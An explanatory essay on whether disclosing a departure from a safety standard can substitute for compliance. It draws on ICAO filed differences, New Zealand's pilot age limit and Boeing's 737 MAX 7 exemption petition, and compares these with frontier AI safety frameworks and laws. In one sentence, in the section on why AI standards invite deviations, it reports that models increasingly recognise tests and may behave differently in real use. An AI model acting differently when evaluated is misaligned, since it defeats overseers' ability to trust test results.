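# Disclosed deviations from AI safety standards and whether disclosure can substitute for compliance

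## What a disclosed deviation is and what it would have to replace

A disclosed deviation is a departure from a safety requirement that the responsible party reports to a regulator, to other people it affects, or to the public. Under many safety regimes, a national aviation authority, a car maker or an employer may be able to depart from a rule if it gives notice, explains its reasons, or publishes a plan for meeting the rule later. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have written similar clauses into their own safety policies, and several governments have since built laws on those policies. The test for all these arrangements is whether reporting a departure leaves people as well protected as following the rule would have.

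A requirement here is a provision of a standard, a law or a published policy that sets out what a party must do. A deviation is any departure from a requirement, whether or not it is permitted or disclosed. An exemption is an authority's advance permission not to meet a requirement, so an agency that declines to punish a violation afterwards has not granted one. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone and "exemption" when that authority is only implied. For most purposes, "exemption" can cover both.

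Under a comply-or-explain rule, a party must either follow a provision or state publicly why it does not. Nobody grants permission, so whoever reads the explanation has to judge it.

### An aircraft built at home

In the United States, an amateur can build an aeroplane and carry passengers in it even though it does not meet the standards for factory-built aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives it an "experimental" certificate, and it must carry a placard warning passengers. *Changes to Passenger Warning Placards in New FAA Order* (2017), a notice from the Experimental Aircraft Association, gives the wording: "Passenger warning ― this aircraft does not comply with federal safety regulations for standard aircraft." The regulation, in the May 2025 text that CustomsMobile reproduces, also requires the operator to tell each person carried, and air traffic control, that the aircraft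 is experimental. Unless the FAA authorises more, the aircraft may fly only by day and under visual flight rules, and it must keep away from densely populated areas and congested airways.

Home-built aircraft have crashed more often than comparable aircraft, even though passengers are given a very plain warning. According to the NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the US accident investigator, they made up nearly 10 per cent of the country's general aviation fleet (roughly, civil flying outside the airlines) but had about 15 per cent of its accidents and 21 per cent of its fatal accidents in 2011. Fleet share is a rough basis for comparison because some aircraft fly much more than others. General Aviation News (2012) reported better figures from the same study, which show that from 2001 to 2011 home-built aircraft had more than twice the accident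 rate of comparable aircraft in similar operations, and more than three times the fatal accident rate. Fatal accidents later fell to 27 in the year to September 2017, from 33 the year before, according to AviationPros' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Accident Totals Drop to Historic Lows* (2017), but these are totals, not rates.

The placard is still useful to passengers, who can read it and decline to board. People under the flight path don't see the placard and have no such choice, which is presumably why the regulation protects them by restricting where the aircraft may fly.

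### The five parts of a deviation regime

Like any regime of this kind, the aircraft rule has five parts: the requirement, the permitted ground for departing from it, what the party must disclose and to whom, who decides, and what happens next.

A requirement has to be definite enough for someone to notice a departure from it. Some requirements are non-waivable, meaning that the rules allow no deviation from them, disclosed or not. Where the rules do allow a deviation, the grounds may be an emergency, a general rule that fits an unusual case badly, or an alternative measure that provides an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it protects as well as the requirement it replaces. A party that only needs more time may have to offer an implementation plan, which sets dates for meeting the requirement. An authority, an outside auditor or the party itself may decide whether the deviation is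 allowed. The deviation may then lead to a time limit, a lost privilege, a penalty or no consequence.

ACUS recommends that agencies let applicants show that their conduct will achieve the same purpose as full compliance, treat similar parties alike, announce how long a permission lasts, and publish written reasons. It also suggests that an agency that keeps granting the same exemption should consider rewriting the rule.

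A recent AI proposal has the same structure. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers hold back each new checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from internal use until a fixed period for safety testing has passed. No legislature has adopted the idea, but it includes a carefully drawn exception for emergencies.

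| Part | Home-built aircraft | annawang's proposed waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Federal safety regulations for standard aircraft | No internal use beyond safety testing until a set number of days (10 at first, perhaps 90 later) after the developer files the checkpoint's digital fingerprint with an auditor |
| Ground | An amateur built the aircraft | A specific incident, such as a harmful model already doing damage that a patched model could counter |
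| Disclosure | Placard and advice to passengers; notice to air traffic control | By implication, the named checkpoint and the incident, to the auditor |
| Who decides | The FAA | The auditor, and then a standards or legislative body, which confirms or revokes |
| What follows | Limits on when and where the aircraft may fly | Use of that one checkpoint for that one incident only |

In both columns, the deviating party gives something up and someone else can refuse the deviation. Without those two features, the party has only given notice that it is deviating.

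### Three things "substitute" can mean

The claim that disclosure can substitute for compliance has at least three readings, and they come apart easily.

The claim that disclosure can substitute for compliance can mean that a party that discloses has met its legal duty, and that no regulator can punish it for the missing measure. The text of the rule determines whether this is true.

It can also be a claim that people face no more risk after the deviation than they would have under compliance. The text of the rule can't settle that claim. Someone has to compare the two levels of risk, and the result usually depends on what the party does in place of the missing measure, because a notice alone doesn't remove any hazard.

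The claim may instead be that disclosure gives other people the information they need to protect themselves or force a correction, even if the risk is higher for now. For that to work, the information has to reach someone who can do one of those things, and reach them before the harm occurs.

In an invented case, a law requires developers of the most capable AI models to install a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons on every route by which customers reach a model. A developer may leave the filter out for technical reasons if it publishes the omission and the reasons. One company finds that the filter slows its service for programmers, so it releases the model on that service without the filter. In its launch documents, the company plainly discloses the omission and says that it considers the added risk small and hopes to install the filter within three months.

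The company has met its legal duty in full. Suppose the filter would have stopped nineteen of every twenty dangerous requests. On the programmers' service, all twenty now reach the model, and the published paragraph stops none of them. It may even show an attacker which service to target. People outside the company can't do much with the information either. Customers can change supplier, but they are no more likely than anyone else to be infected by a released pathogen, and the people who would be infected cannot opt out of the risk. The regulator learns of the gap on release day, when everyone else does, and this particular law gives it no power to order the company to restore the filter.

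Small changes to the story alter the result. If the company admitted only customers whose identity and purpose it had checked, and reviewed their requests, the risk might be as low as with the filter, because these checks would replace it. If the company had to notify the regulator thirty days ahead, and the regulator could refuse, the regulator could force a correction. The protection would then come from the power to refuse, which the regulator could hardly use without the notice.

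### How voluntary frameworks came into law

AI lawmakers are most concerned with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These developers make their safety promises in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a published account of how the developer will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Much of a typical framework consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) describes as if-then commitments. For example, if a model is found to give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer applies stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. A system card is published with a particular model and describes how the developer trained and tested it and what its limitations are. In a risk report, the developer periodically assesses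 the overall risk of its models and explains why it is proceeding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised outside review of its risk reports when it revised its framework in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. A reader would therefore look first in the framework for requirements and in the system card or risk report for deviations.

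METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a framework in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks of their own. In the text of the agreement, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, the companies promise that, in the extreme, they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. The agreement also allowed disclosed departures from the start. Because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches "may evolve", and in that case they will give their reasons in public updates.

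By December 2025, twelve companies had published AI safety frameworks. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework.

Lawmakers then began to rely on these documents. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of models that pose systemic risk. Developers can show that they meet those duties by signing and following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes writing a framework and following it. A developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes official guidelines under which such a developer might submit a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information. This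 resembles comply or explain, except that the explanation goes to a regulator and the legal duty still applies. Meta declined to sign. The Commission lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter alone, so xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*).

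California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it or face fines. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. The thinking, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is that companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

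AI developers still make voluntary safety pledges. On 4 December 2026 LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles". In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing an industry body to test models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. So for now, many of the requirements a frontier developer might deviate from are ones it wrote itself.

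### Why AI standards invite deviations

An engineer can specify the thickness of a beam because other engineers have established what load it will bear. AI safety standards have little comparable science to draw on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes immature scientific foundations and the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once many of them score near the top. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use. A rule that names a particular test can therefore become outdated quickly, and a developer that keeps following it may be wasting effort that would do more good elsewhere.

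Developers can therefore have good reasons to deviate, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* accepts them. One of its recitals describes finding the most effective methods as an evolving challenge and welcomes more efficient alternatives if a developer can demonstrate equal or superior safety outcomes.

Not every departure has that excuse. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, a spokesperson told the press that the pace of AI and uncertainties in the field had always meant rapid changes to the policy. But the change that drew attention, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, was that the company would no longer halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. This argument rests on marginal risk, meaning the risk a developer adds to what other developers' models already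 pose, and has more to do with competition than with better testing. A clause meant to allow better methods can also be used to justify this kind of change, unless somebody checks the reason for the departure.

The immaturity that justifies dropping a method also makes it difficult to prove that the replacement is as good. Showing an equivalent level of safety requires knowing what that level is, but frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, whereas aviation and nuclear power use them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries. The median was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8, and no company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would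 tolerate. The scores reflect what the companies had written, not what they did, so a low score does not prove bad practice. It does suggest that outsiders have little to measure a deviation against. For example, if a framework provides for a pause in development only "as appropriate", a developer that never pauses may not have deviated from it.

Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened from one version to the next without clear justification. They argue that, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. The EU code requires signatories to include such a log with every update and to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version.

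## Notifying a difference: the rule in international aviation

International aviation has allowed disclosed deviations from common standards since 1944. Its governing treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), often called the Chicago Convention, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to write those standards. ICAO is now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. A state may depart from an ICAO standard without permission, but it must tell ICAO, which must tell the other states. Those states may then turn away the deviating state's pilots and aircraft.

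### From a new standard to a filed difference

ICAO's 36-state Council adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote and sends it to all member states. The standard takes effect unless a majority of them register disapproval. ICAO collects the standards in annexes to the treaty. For example, Annex 1 covers pilots' licences and Annex 8 covers the airworthiness of aircraft.

Each state then has to compare its own rules with ICAO's text. Under Article 38, it must immediately notify ICAO of a difference if it finds full compliance impracticable, cannot bring its rules into line with an amended standard, or simply considers a different rule necessary. After an amendment is adopted, the state has sixty days to notify the Council of a difference or say what action it proposes to take instead. The Council must then immediately inform all the other states. The state never has to prove an equivalent level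 of safety, whereas an airline asking its national regulator for an exemption usually does.

In practice ICAO allows more than sixty days. When the Council amended the standards for aerodromes on 7 March 2022, ICAO gave states until 18 July to register disapproval and until 3 October to notify differences, a month before the amendment applied. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (2025) set a similar timetable. The Council adopted that amendment on 2 April, and states had to notify differences before 27 October. If a state keeps to these dates, other states learn of its difference before any crew has to fly with it.

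The duty to notify differences under Article 38 applies only to standards. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper the Council put to member states in 2013, defines a standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for the safety or regularity of air navigation, and to which states "will conform". Uniform application of a recommended practice is only desirable, and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. ICAO urges states to notify differences from recommended practices too, but a state that does not has not broken Article 38.

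Article 12 does not allow states to deviate from the rules of flight over the high seas. The only rules in force there are those made under the Convention, so two aircraft that meet in mid-ocean follow the same rules, whatever differences their governments have filed.

### Who reads the notice

For decades ICAO printed the differences in paper supplements to the annexes, but the supplements came out too late to be much use. In 2013 ICAO found that in some cases they took an average of 22 months to appear after an amendment became applicable, and the slowest took 45 months. ICAO thought the delays might have discouraged states from reporting differences at all.

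In 2011 ICAO moved the process online. It loaded the new system, Electronic Filing of Differences, with data it already held on 153 states and asked them to check the entries. A state now goes through an annex provision by provision and puts each difference into a category. The European Commission (2025), in a proposal on the aviation emissions annex, described three of these categories: the national rule may be more exacting than ICAO's, may reach the same end by other means, or may be less protective. So a filed difference isn't always a shortfall. According to ICAO training slides (2018), entries count as notifications, and become visible to other states in the published reports, only after the state has validated the whole annex.

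Annex 15 requires each state to publish its significant differences in its aeronautical information publication, the official manual for anyone flying there, because few pilots will search a treaty database before a flight. This requirement is broader than the duty in Article 38, since it also covers recommended practices and ICAO's operating procedures. ICAO holds airlines responsible for knowing what the manual contains.

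Officials of other states have had better access than the public. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described secure web pages where these officials could read ICAO's full audit reports and its database of findings and differences. A state could choose to show the public only a one-page chart.

### What a filed difference costs

Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences, provided that the rules behind them are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. If a state's rules fall below those standards, other states no longer have to recognise its certificates and licences, though they may still choose to let its crews in.

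Article 33 also constrains states whose rules are stricter than ICAO's. In November 2006 ICAO raised its age limit for captains on international flights from 60 to 65, on condition that the other pilot was under 60. The FAA, the American regulator, immediately applied the new limit to foreign airlines, but Congress did not raise the limit for American airlines until December 2007. For about a year, a 62-year-old captain for a foreign airline could land an airliner in the United States when an American airline could not employ a captain of that age on the same route.

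Articles 39 and 40 apply the rule to particular aircraft and people. If an aircraft or a pilot does not fully meet the relevant standard, Article 39 requires the aircraft's certificate or the pilot's licence to list every shortfall. Under Article 40, a pilot whose licence has such a list may not fly internationally without permission from each state whose territory the flight enters. An inspector abroad can therefore find the deviation on the licence itself.

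### New Zealand's older captains

New Zealand has filed a difference from the same ICAO age limit, which currently bars pilots from international commercial flights at 60 if they fly alone and at 65 if they fly with another pilot. CAA New Zealand, the aviation regulator, explains that the country did so because its Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits age discrimination in employment. An earlier law had exempted pilots from the ban, but Parliament dropped that exemption.

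New Zealand deviated because the standard conflicted with another law. It did not have to show that older pilots are as safe as younger ones. Its regulator judges fitness to fly and can step in if a pilot shows signs of physical or cognitive decline. This is an alternative measure of a sort, but no other state has to accept it as equivalent.

A pilot aged 65 or over who wants to fly abroad can ask the regulator to print the Article 39 endorsement on their licence. The airline then needs permission from every state on the route. This can be an approval issued to that airline, a statement in the foreign state's aeronautical publication, or a matching difference that the foreign state has filed. CAA New Zealand warns airlines not to assume that they have permission.

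The United States does not accept a filed difference as a substitute for compliance in its airspace. In 2012 an Auckland lawyer asked the FAA whether New Zealand's filing would cover New Zealand aircraft there, and the agency's lawyers replied that filing a difference "serves the purpose of notification only". An American regulation requires foreign airlines to follow the ICAO standards on licensing, operations and airworthiness. The FAA applies it even to aircraft that only pass overhead, except when an emergency forces a flight into American airspace.

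| Flight under a New Zealand captain aged 66 | Result |
|---|---|
| Auckland to Wellington | New Zealand allows it if the captain is fit; ICAO's limit covers only international flights |
| Auckland to Sydney | Australia has filed a difference too and usually allows it |
| Auckland to Sydney, with an alternate airport in a third state | The airline must check the third state's age limit |
| Auckland to Los Angeles, or across American territory to another country | The United States refuses, except in an emergency |
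| Over the Pacific, in international airspace under American air traffic control | The United States does not apply the age limit |

A state's refusal to accept a deviation can affect flights to other countries, because those flights may need an alternate airport in that state in case they can't reach their destination. In 2004, when the limit for captains was still 60, Air New Zealand demoted David McAlister, a senior Boeing 747 pilot, to first officer at that age. *McAlister v Air New Zealand Limited* (2009), a decision of the Supreme Court of New Zealand, records that Australia, Fiji, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had declined to adopt the limit, but the United States, Singapore and Hong Kong applied it. The limit affected even flights to Japan, because their alternate airport was on Guam, an American territory.

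The same problem arose again after the change to 65. Garth McGearty, a Boeing 777 captain, reached that age in July 2017. Under the union agreement, captains in his position could retire or transfer, usually to the smaller A320, where base pay was $80,000 a year lower, according to RNZ's *Air NZ pilot wins age discrimination case* (2025). He did neither, and the airline put him on unpaid leave. In October 2025 the Employment Court held that Air New Zealand had unlawfully discriminated against him, because it could have adjusted its rosters without unreasonable disruption. The ruling is not final, because the Court of Appeal of New Zealand gave the airline leave to appeal in *Air New Zealand Ltd v McGearty* (2026).

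Canadian airlines face the same barrier. HRD's *WestJet must accommodate pilots over 65, arbitrator rules* reports that WestJet was found to have domestic flying it could offer to pilots over 65, but that the arbitrator would not require it to route flights around the United States for them.

New Zealand's notice did not by itself protect people on the ground in Los Angeles. If the age limit makes them safer, it does so because the FAA keeps the older captains out. In that airspace the result is the same as if New Zealand had complied, and New Zealand's airline and pilots bear the burden. But the FAA turns away a fit captain of 66 along with an unfit one, and it never has to compare New Zealand's medical checks with the age limit they replace.

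The pilot age limit may also be wrong. Several large aviation states had declined the limit of 60 before ICAO abandoned it, and in 2025 the airlines' trade association proposed raising the current limit to 67. Canada, Australia, Brazil, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom supported the change, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Urges President Trump to Advocate for Raising the Pilot Retirement Age*. When many states file the same difference, the rule should be reviewed, as ACUS advises for repeated exemptions.

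### How well states notify

Other states can refuse only what they know about, and many states have been poor at notifying their differences. ICAO checks this through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, in which auditors ask each state a standard list of questions about its laws, staff and inspections. Earlier audits found that more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences, according to ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019). ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, shows an improvement, with effective systems in over 60 per cent of audited states.

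States do much worse at publishing their differences for pilots and airlines. In the same period, 80 per cent of states still had difficulty identifying and publishing their significant differences. This failure is arguably more serious, because these are the notices meant for the people who fly.

ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) counted 188 states, nearly the whole membership, that had at some point notified differences through the electronic filing system, but the audit report found that only 43 per cent had used it between 2022 and 2024. Some of the remaining states may have sent paper forms in those three years, but ICAO amends its annexes so often that many of the older entries are probably out of date.

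These numbers all come from ICAO and mostly measure whether a state has a working procedure. They don't measure how many real differences go unfiled, which is what a foreign airline would most like to know. ICAO also does not validate the information that states enter themselves.

Much of the failure seems to come from a lack of capacity. The 2013 paper found that most of the states that failed in this duty had no effective procedure for carrying it out, and that 52 per cent of audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Amendments arrived faster than small authorities could process them. Translation made some provisions unclear, and newer standards that set a goal without prescribing a method made it harder to tell whether a state complied. In 2025 a commission of ICAO's Assembly was still calling for clearer guidance on notifying differences.

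The audits give some idea of what states leave unreported. By the end of 2024, 57 per cent of states had not regulated runway end safety areas, the cleared strips beyond a runway that limit the damage when an aircraft overruns, or ensured that airports provide them. ICAO does not report how many of those states had filed a difference. If a state has not, a foreign crew will find no mention of the shortfall in its manual and may reasonably expect the strip to be there. Auditors also found departures from national rules that the authorities had neither documented nor assessed for risk.

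ICAO labels the most dangerous cases separately, as significant safety concerns. The label applies when a state lets an airline or other licence holder keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. Every member state can see these concerns, whether or not the responsible state has reported anything.

The rules also give states a reason not to report differences. A state that files a less protective difference risks having other states refuse its crews, while one that files nothing keeps its recognition until somebody finds out. ICAO was aware of this tension in 2013, when it proposed making validated differences easier for everyone to see and, in the same sentence, asked for a means of preventing their misuse. The more a state stands to lose by reporting honestly, the more the system depends on inspection to find unreported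 differences.

### When one state inspects another's regulator

The United States checks foreign regulators itself as well as relying on notices. Since 1992 the FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment programme has examined whether a foreign regulator holds its airlines to ICAO's standards on licensing, operations and airworthiness. If the regulator fails, the FAA places the country in Category 2. The country's airlines may keep their existing services to the United States, under closer inspection, but they cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under American flight codes.

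The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. For more than two years, Mexican airlines could not add routes to their largest foreign market because of failings in their government's oversight, regardless of their individual safety records. Such restrictions give airlines a reason to press their regulator to improve.

A Category 2 rating is based on the assessors' own review of the foreign regulator's work, not on what the state reports, so staying silent protects a state less than it does under Article 38. The threat to refuse aircraft is strongest when it comes from a country that many airlines need to reach. A small state can refuse them on the same legal basis, but a large airline may hardly notice the loss.

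### What an AI developer's notice lacks

An AI developer's announcement that it has departed from its safety framework resembles filing a difference, except that the developer can remove the discrepancy by editing its own framework. New Zealand cannot change the international age limit on its own. Its filing records how its national rule differs from a text the member states agreed on, and the difference stays visible as long as both remain in force.

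The readers differ even more. The FAA's lawyers knew the standard, had a regulation that specified how to respond to a shortfall, and controlled the airspace that Air New Zealand wanted to enter. Some readers of a system card may understand the tests just as well, but most are researchers, journalists and customers, none of whom can keep the model off the market. The European Commission is closer to the FAA's position, though its enforcement powers would not depend on what a developer published.

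Even a government with the power to refuse an AI model would get less protection from doing so than it gets from refusing an aircraft. When the United States turns away an unsafe aircraft, it keeps the danger out too. A country that blocks an AI model can still suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic that someone elsewhere prepared with the model's help. Refusal would protect people properly only if the countries where the developers and their users are based joined in.

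States also have a reason to hold each other to the standard, because each has its own airspace to protect and its own airlines to get accepted abroad. If one state falls short, the others have grounds to shut its crews out. AI developers have no licences to withhold from one another, and competition can push them to relax their standards, as it did when Anthropic weakened its promise to halt work. When one developer falls short, the others can take that as grounds to do the same.

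Another reason not to borrow Article 38 unchanged is that its drafters settled for notice partly because they were dealing with sovereign states, which no higher authority could order to comply. Governments can order companies to comply, so a legislature that asks an AI developer only for a notice has chosen a weaker tool than it needed to.

The filing format would be easier to apply to AI. A developer could go through its commitments one by one, mark each departure as more exacting, different in method or less protective, and send the list to a regulator a month before the changes took effect. It would then have to label each weakened safeguard "less protective", which is hard to do in a general announcement that its approach has evolved.

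## Exemptions granted on proof of equal safety

A government that departs from an ICAO standard only has to notify ICAO of the difference, but a manufacturer or airline that wants to depart from one of its own government's aviation rules must disclose this in an application and follow the rule in full until the regulator agrees. This arrangement should protect people as well as the rule would, provided the applicant can prove equal safety and the regulator is able to judge the proof.

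### A petition's path through the FAA

In the United States, anyone may petition the FAA for an exemption from its regulations. Under section 11.81 of the FAA's *General Rulemaking Procedures*, the petition must name the exact provision, the extent of the relief and the reason for it. It must explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, not just the applicant. It must also explain either why the exemption would not adversely affect safety or how it would provide a level of safety at least equal to the rule's.

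The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ* says that the agency may grant an exemption that is in the public interest and provides an equivalent level of safety. The underlying statute, section 44701(f) of Title 49, mentions only the public interest, so the equal-safety requirement comes largely from the FAA itself.

Applicants must file at least 120 days before they need the exemption. The FAA then publishes a summary in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and usually allows 20 days for comments. It can skip publication and comment for good cause, after considering whether the exemption would set a precedent, whether it has granted identical ones before, whether delay would hurt the applicant, and whether the applicant filed on time.

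The FAA puts its written decision in a public docket. It can attach conditions and limitations to an exemption and later amend them on its own initiative. A rejected applicant has 60 days to ask for reconsideration, and must present a significant new fact or show that the FAA made a factual or legal error.

An FAA exemption does not bind other countries. If the applicant wants to use it abroad, the FAA checks it against the ICAO standards. If the exemption falls short but the FAA still thinks foreign use is in the public interest, the agency files a difference with ICAO.

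The FAA also cannot excuse anyone from an act of Congress. In 2022, a 2020 law stood in the way of certifying two new versions of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules*, Boeing's chief executive threatened to cancel one of them, the MAX 10, and Congress amended the law.

### Compliance by another method

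Aircraft designers can also depart from the letter of a rule without an exemption. Under section 21.21 of the aviation regulations, the FAA can certify a design that does not meet a provision if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. Suppose a rule calls for a mechanical lock on a lever, and the designer shows that an electronic lock stops the same movement just as reliably. FAA engineers can accept the electronic lock during certification and record their reasons in a memorandum.

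This finding involves no petition and normally no public comment. The FAA also treats the aircraft's design as legally compliant, whereas an exempted design is non-compliant but excused.

An equivalent-safety finding requires a compensating feature that already exists, so a promise to fix the problem in two years doesn't qualify. A manufacturer that has only that promise and a temporary precaution has to ask for an exemption, as Boeing did for the smallest 737 MAX.

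### Boeing's petition for the 737 MAX 7

Airliners blow hot air into the front rim of each engine's casing to keep ice from forming. This part, the inlet, is made of carbon composite on the 737 MAX and metal on older 737s. In June 2023 the FAA received a report that the anti-ice system could overheat the MAX's inlet if it ran for more than five minutes in dry air under certain conditions.

According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (August 2023), the inlet could then break off and smash a window or damage the wing or tail, and the crew might lose control. Even if they kept control, the extra drag could leave some flights without enough fuel to reach an airport. Nobody had reported such a failure in service.

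Under the directive, pilots of MAX 8s and 9s already in service could use the system only in actual or expected icing conditions. The directive applied to 402 US-registered aircraft and cost about $85 per aircraft for an hour's work on the manuals. The FAA considered the danger urgent enough to skip advance public comment. It called the measure interim because Boeing was still developing a modification.

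The MAX 7 had the same fault but no certificate yet, and to get one it had to meet every safety regulation. Boeing asked to be exempted from several of them until 31 May 2026, while it designed and certified a fix. Until then, MAX 7 pilots would follow the same instruction as everyone else. In April 2023 the FAA had already published another petition for the MAX 7, in which Boeing asked for until March 2027 to change the electronics that control the flaps and slats.

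Boeing argued that an inlet breakup was "extremely improbable" because it would take several independent failures in particular conditions. It added that the MAX had flown more than 6.5 million hours without losing a part to this kind of overheating.

That record is too short to prove the claim. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if no failures occur in a given number of hours, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below three failures in that number of hours. For 6.5 million hours, the limit is about one failure in every 2.2 million. FAA guidance treats "extremely improbable" as something like one in a billion flight hours, so the record would have to be more than 400 times longer to support the claim with the same confidence.

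This doesn't mean that the risk was high. Engineers can rarely observe such small probabilities directly, so they estimate how often each component fails and multiply the figures. This works only if the accident requires several independent failures, which two retired FAA safety engineers, Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, disputed. They told the Seattle Times, in a report carried by The Spokesman-Review, that a pilot forgetting to switch the system off would be enough to cause it. The cockpit had no alert to remind the crew. Dostert added that the same lapse could damage both engines at once. A spokesman for American Airlines' pilots said it was "not uncommon" for crews of other aircraft to leave the system on by mistake.

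Boeing also argued that the MAX 7 would be no less safe than the MAX 8s and 9s carrying passengers every day. This may well have been true, but the petition was supposed to measure the aircraft against the rule, and Boeing was measuring it against aircraft that the FAA had already found to have an unsafe condition. John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, said the two cases called for different answers. The FAA could wait on the MAX 7, but for the existing fleet the alternative to an instruction was to ground hundreds of aircraft, which he thought excessive.

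Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024), who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, objected that an exemption would also weaken Boeing's incentive to fix the fault. With an exemption, Boeing could sell the aircraft before repairing it.

The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) described the request in two sentences on 4 December and set a comment deadline of 26 December. The Foundation for Aviation Safety, a group set up by a former Boeing manager, filed an objection on 24 December. Observers still expected the FAA to grant the petition as early as January, according to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*.

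On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The blowout was unrelated to the anti-ice system, but it brought Boeing under intense scrutiny. Duckworth pressed the company's chief executive in person, and on 29 January, FlightGlobal reported, Boeing withdrew the petition and said it would complete an engineering solution during certification. Boeing maintained that the exemption would have followed established FAA processes.

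The FAA therefore never ruled on whether the precaution was good enough. The public notice mattered because it gave the critics a specific request to oppose and a few weeks to do so. But their technical objections were already public before the blowout, and it took that unrelated accident and a senator's intervention to change the outcome.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August, after requiring a redesigned anti-ice system that prevents the inlet from overheating (FAA, 2026). The MAX 10 followed on 20 October (CAPA, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Boeing may deliver the first MAX 7 to Southwest Airlines as soon as 14 December, and passengers should be able to fly on it next spring (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*, 2026).

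Certification came two months after the exemption would have expired. The anti-ice system caused only part of the delay. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) reported that the FAA also required changes to the flight-control software and the crew alerts. But if the FAA had granted the exemption and Boeing had then missed the deadline, the agency would have had to ground Southwest's new aircraft or extend the exemption. Pilots of the MAX 8 and 9 still had to remember the switch after Boeing withdrew the petition.

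### Whether the judge is good enough

An application is also only as reliable as the people who write and assess it. The earlier history of the MAX gives reasons to doubt both. Duckworth wrote that FAA managers had overruled more than six of their own technical experts, who wanted a backup for the rudder cable in case engine debris cut it.

Duckworth enclosed minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting about MCAS, the flight-control software later implicated in two crashes that killed 346 people. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing staff decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function. Duckworth says at least one employee who approved this plan was authorised to do certification work for the FAA.

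An exemption is worth more than a notice because the regulator judges the case independently. The FAA gives up some of that independence when it relies on the applicant to describe a system and partly on the applicant's staff to judge it.

### A standing exception over Washington

Some deviations need no petition because the rule contains an exception for a whole category of flights. American regulations require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B Out, equipment that continually broadcasts their position. Government aircraft on sensitive missions may switch it off, since the broadcast reveals their position to anyone listening, not only to other pilots.

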